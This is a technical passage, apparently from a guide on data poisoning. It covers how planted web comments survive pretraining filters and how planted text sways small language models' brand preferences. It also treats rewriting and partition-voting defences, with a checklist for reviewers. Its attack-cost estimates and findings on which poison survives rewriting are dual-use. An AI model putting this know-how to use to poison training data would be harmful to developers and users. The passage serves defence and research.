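| Near-duplicates | 23% of documents | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | 14% of the remaining text | 9.7 billion |

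The developers found exact duplicates by comparing hashes of whole documents across the entire collection. They used MinHash to find candidate near-duplicates, compared these directly, and kept the version with the latest crawl date. They then searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, and kept at least one occurrence of each.

They then sorted the documents by topic, scored their quality with a classifier, and repeated some of the best ones in the training data. They chose the mix of topics and sources by training many small models and comparing the results on standard tasks.

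This is data cleaning, and the developers judged it by ordinary quality measures. Some choices that were sensible for that purpose could help an adversary. For example, they split the collection into 32 parts before looking for near-duplicates, so near-copies in different parts were never compared. If the split was random, two near-copies would land in the same part only about 3 percent of the time. In practice, splitting can leave many duplicates in place. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a dataset of 2 billion documents that had been deduplicated in 16 separate parts. A MinHash search across the whole dataset would have removed another 45 percent.

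If someone plants a comment on a page between two crawls, a rule that keeps the latest version will keep the comment and discard the clean copy. Repeating high-quality documents could also multiply a planted passage if it sits on a page with a high score. Both risks are inferences from the design, and a planting test could measure them.

### Planted comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on many of the same filters. The adversary in their test uses automated tools to post comments on other people's websites and doesn't know which pages will end up in a training set.

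The researchers edited stored pages from Common Crawl rather than posting on real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words, then extracted the text and filtered it as the Olmo 3 developers do. In a separate check, they posted comments on a private WordPress site and confirmed that the comments appeared in the extracted text.

They estimate the chance that a planted comment reaches the final dataset as

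P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page).

Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of those, 28.8 percent were on pages that passed the simple filters, 40.4 percent of the remainder passed the language filters, and 47.1 percent of what was left passed the quality filter, so the filters together kept 5.5 percent of the extracted comments. Multiplying 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 percent gives about 0.13 percent, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 0.15 percent.

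The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on whether a page passes. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. An adversary who chose pages that usually pass might do better than one who rewrote the comments.

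Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because the comments were on different pages, so each document as a whole was unique. The search for repeated passages would probably miss the comments too, even if an adversary posted the same one everywhere, because 37 words take up only about 225 bytes.

Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. At a rate of 0.13 percent, getting that many into the dataset would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The number of pages needed could be much higher, because many sites moderate comments or block automated posts. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent, let people post without an account. Including only those pages lowers the estimated rate to about 0.03 percent.

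The number could also be lower, since an adversary can skip pages without comments. About 4 percent of the planted comments survived extraction and filtering. That survival rate is also the one to track in a planting test, because the people who clean the data can change it but can't change how many websites accept comments.

The same method can rule out a route for poisoning. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements, because ad networks load their content only when a browser opens the page. They then opened 10,000 pages in a browser and still found no advertisers' text in the page text. A defender with limited time can therefore concentrate on comments.

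Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph.

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
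| The trigger for a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived rewriting 70 percent of the time, although their triggers rarely did. Rewriting seems to work well against backdoors with unnatural triggers. It is much less effective against false claims in ordinary prose, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

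### What the planted text did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether surviving comments matter by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from the Olmo 3 dataset. They mixed in text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested each model on pairs of answers that were identical except that the two names were swapped. The table shows how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the adversary's choice, averaged over three pairs of rivals.

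| Model and stage | No planted text | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million, after instruction tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion, after instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

At the lowest rate, the planted text shifted the larger model by 11 percentage points and the smaller one by 3. This may be because the training sets grew with the models, so a share of 0.001 percent was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This explanation fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of planted documents matters more than their share.

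Instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. The conversations used here contained no planted text. With 0.1 percent planted text, the shift fell from 19 points to under 3 in the largest model, and from about 19 to 7 in the smallest. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the effect on the largest model disappeared.

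This is encouraging, but it doesn't justify skipping the cleaning. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and a mild preference for one brand may be easier to train away than a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, which survived later training on clean data. A planting test should therefore examine the model at the stage where people will use it, and also at earlier stages if others may build on those versions.

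Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of the page or removing them. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare successive crawls of a page to find newly added text. Removing comments would discard a lot of honest writing, including most of the text on some discussion pages, so developers should measure that loss too.

Some poisoning survives data-level defences. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that withstood all 11 defences tested.

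### Letting many models vote

Another kind of protection limits the effect of planted records without finding them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following method:

1. Compute a hash of each record and use it to assign the record to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For each new input, let all the models vote and return the answer with the most votes.

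The hash depends only on the record itself, so adding a record doesn't move any other record to a different part. Each planted record therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a loan application, with 620 votes for "will repay" and 380 for "will default". Each planted record can switch at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two, so 120 planted records can at most produce a tie of 500 to 500. The method numbers the classes in advance and breaks ties in favor of the smaller number. The guarantee that planted records can't change the answer therefore covers 120 records if "will repay" has the smaller number, but only 119 if "will default" does.

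In general, the number of added or removed records that can't change the answer is

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival has the smaller class number and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, one calculates this for every rival and takes the lowest result.

Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another, possibly in a different part. A guarantee against 120 changes therefore covers 120 added records but only 60 altered ones.

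The guarantee holds whatever the planted records look like, and it doesn't require any clean data. It applies to each answer separately, and an answer decided by a close vote has little protection. It means only that the answer would have been the same without the planted records, so the answer may still be wrong. Training has to be repeatable, so that the same part of the data always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the records and fixing the random seeds.

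A similar method could protect against poisoning by whole sources. If the courier company assigned all of a contractor's records to the same part, Northside's deliveries would affect only one vote, however many it planted. The guarantee would then be stated as a number of contractors instead of a number of records. This is an inference from the same argument, and the method works only if an adversary can't invent new contractors.

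### Splitting before cleaning

Cleaning the data before splitting it can weaken the guarantee, because one planted record may cause the cleaning to remove several genuine records from different parts.

Debenedetti and colleagues found this problem with differential privacy, a way of training that provably limits how much a model reveals about any single record. They added 256 near-copies of one image to a dataset and made a second version without the original image. The two versions differed in one record before duplicate removal and in 256 afterwards, so the privacy guarantee no longer held. When the theoretical limit on privacy loss was 1, the actual loss was at least 7.5.

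The same reasoning should apply to voting, which they do not discuss. Suppose that one planted record stays in the data and causes the lender's near-duplicate filter to remove eight genuine records, all from different parts. That planted record can then change nine votes instead of one. Fourteen such records could change 126 votes, so a guarantee of 120 changes would cover only 13 planted records.

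More generally, the lender has to divide the guarantee by the largest number of records that one planted record can add to or remove from the cleaned data. That number often has no useful limit. With transitive closure, one record can merge two large groups. In a detector that calculates its cut-off from the whole dataset, one record can slightly move the cut-off for every record.

The remedy is to split the raw data first and clean each part separately. Levine and Feizi's theorem allows any repeatable training procedure within a part, including one that cleans the data. A planted record then affects at most one vote, however many of its neighbours the cleaning removes.

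Exact copies have the same hash, so they end up in the same part, where the cleaning can find them. Near-copies usually end up in different parts and are missed, but the guarantee already counts each one as a separate planted record. Fixed rules that check each record on its own, such as an upper age limit of 120, are safe to apply before the split. The main disadvantage of cleaning each part separately is that detectors have less data to learn from.

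### The cost of voting

Splitting the data also leaves each model with fewer training examples. In Levine and Feizi's tests, this mattered little for handwritten digits but a great deal for harder images. The table below shows how many training records could be added or removed with the answer guaranteed to stay correct, for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Guarantee |
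|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of parts. Using more parts raises that limit, but it also makes the individual models worse, so they disagree more. On the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, using more parts reduced both accuracy and the guarantee.

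Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5 percent of test images correctly, compared with 35.9 percent for three parts and 18.3 percent for 16. Total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9 with 16 parts, because they also used smaller models. But classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14, since every model has to vote.

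They also found some protection beyond the guarantee. With 16 parts, the guarantee covers at most eight planted images, but when they planted 1,281 images with a one-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time against a single model and less than 1 percent of the time against the vote. With a large, obvious patch as the trigger, voting helped against 32 planted images but hardly at all against 384. Detectors may complement voting, because the patch that defeats the vote should be easier for them to find.

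The standard guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that a single planted record can switch any model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many wrong labels it would take to switch each model. Suppose ten models vote seven to three, and the winner would also win a tie. The standard guarantee is two wrong labels. If each of the seven models needs at least 40 wrong labels to switch, an adversary needs at least 120 to switch three of them, and the guarantee rises to 119.

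On CIFAR-10, their method with ten parts guaranteed the median image's classification against up to 26.5 percent more label changes than the standard method with 1,000 parts. This makes voting look much more practical, since ten models take far less compute to train than 1,000. But the guarantee covers only changed labels, not added records, and the main results are for infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation.

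The best recent result for language models is in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026). They divided 50,000 examples of choosing a software tool into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an adversary would have to change at least 249 records, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

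A version that fine-tuned only the last three layers was about six times faster. Its median guarantee was 163 records and its accuracy was 54 percent.

In another test, Ghitu and Wicker split the data into only 20 parts and poisoned 10 percent of it, far more than any guarantee for 20 models could cover. Where the attack worked best, its success rate still fell from 48.9 to 5.7 percent.

These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. Protecting pretraining in the same way would be very expensive, because a guarantee against 250 added documents requires at least 500 models, each pretrained on about 0.2 percent of the text.

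### A checklist for accepting a dataset

A reviewer should accept a cleaned dataset only if the answer to each of these questions is yes, or if someone has explained in writing why the question doesn't apply:

1. Does the threat statement specify who can add or change records, how many, and what they would gain?
2. Has the team run a planting test on the current pipeline, including records by someone who knew its rules?
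3. Do the results list survivors for each kind of test record, with the number planted?
4. Is the largest number of planted records likely to survive well below the number that caused harm in the training tests?
5. Do the results list honest records lost for every subgroup that matters, and has someone read a sample of them?
6. Did the team test trained models for the feared behaviour, and did the test records cause it when nobody cleaned the data?
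7. Did the ordinary accuracy figures come from a trusted test set that the pipeline did not clean?
8. Can the team still retrieve removed and merged records, with their sources and arrival times?
9. If the team relies on a voting guarantee, did it split the data before any step that compares records?
10. Has the team kept the test records, and every model trained on them, out of real use?
11. Will the team repeat the planting test whenever the rules or the data sources change?
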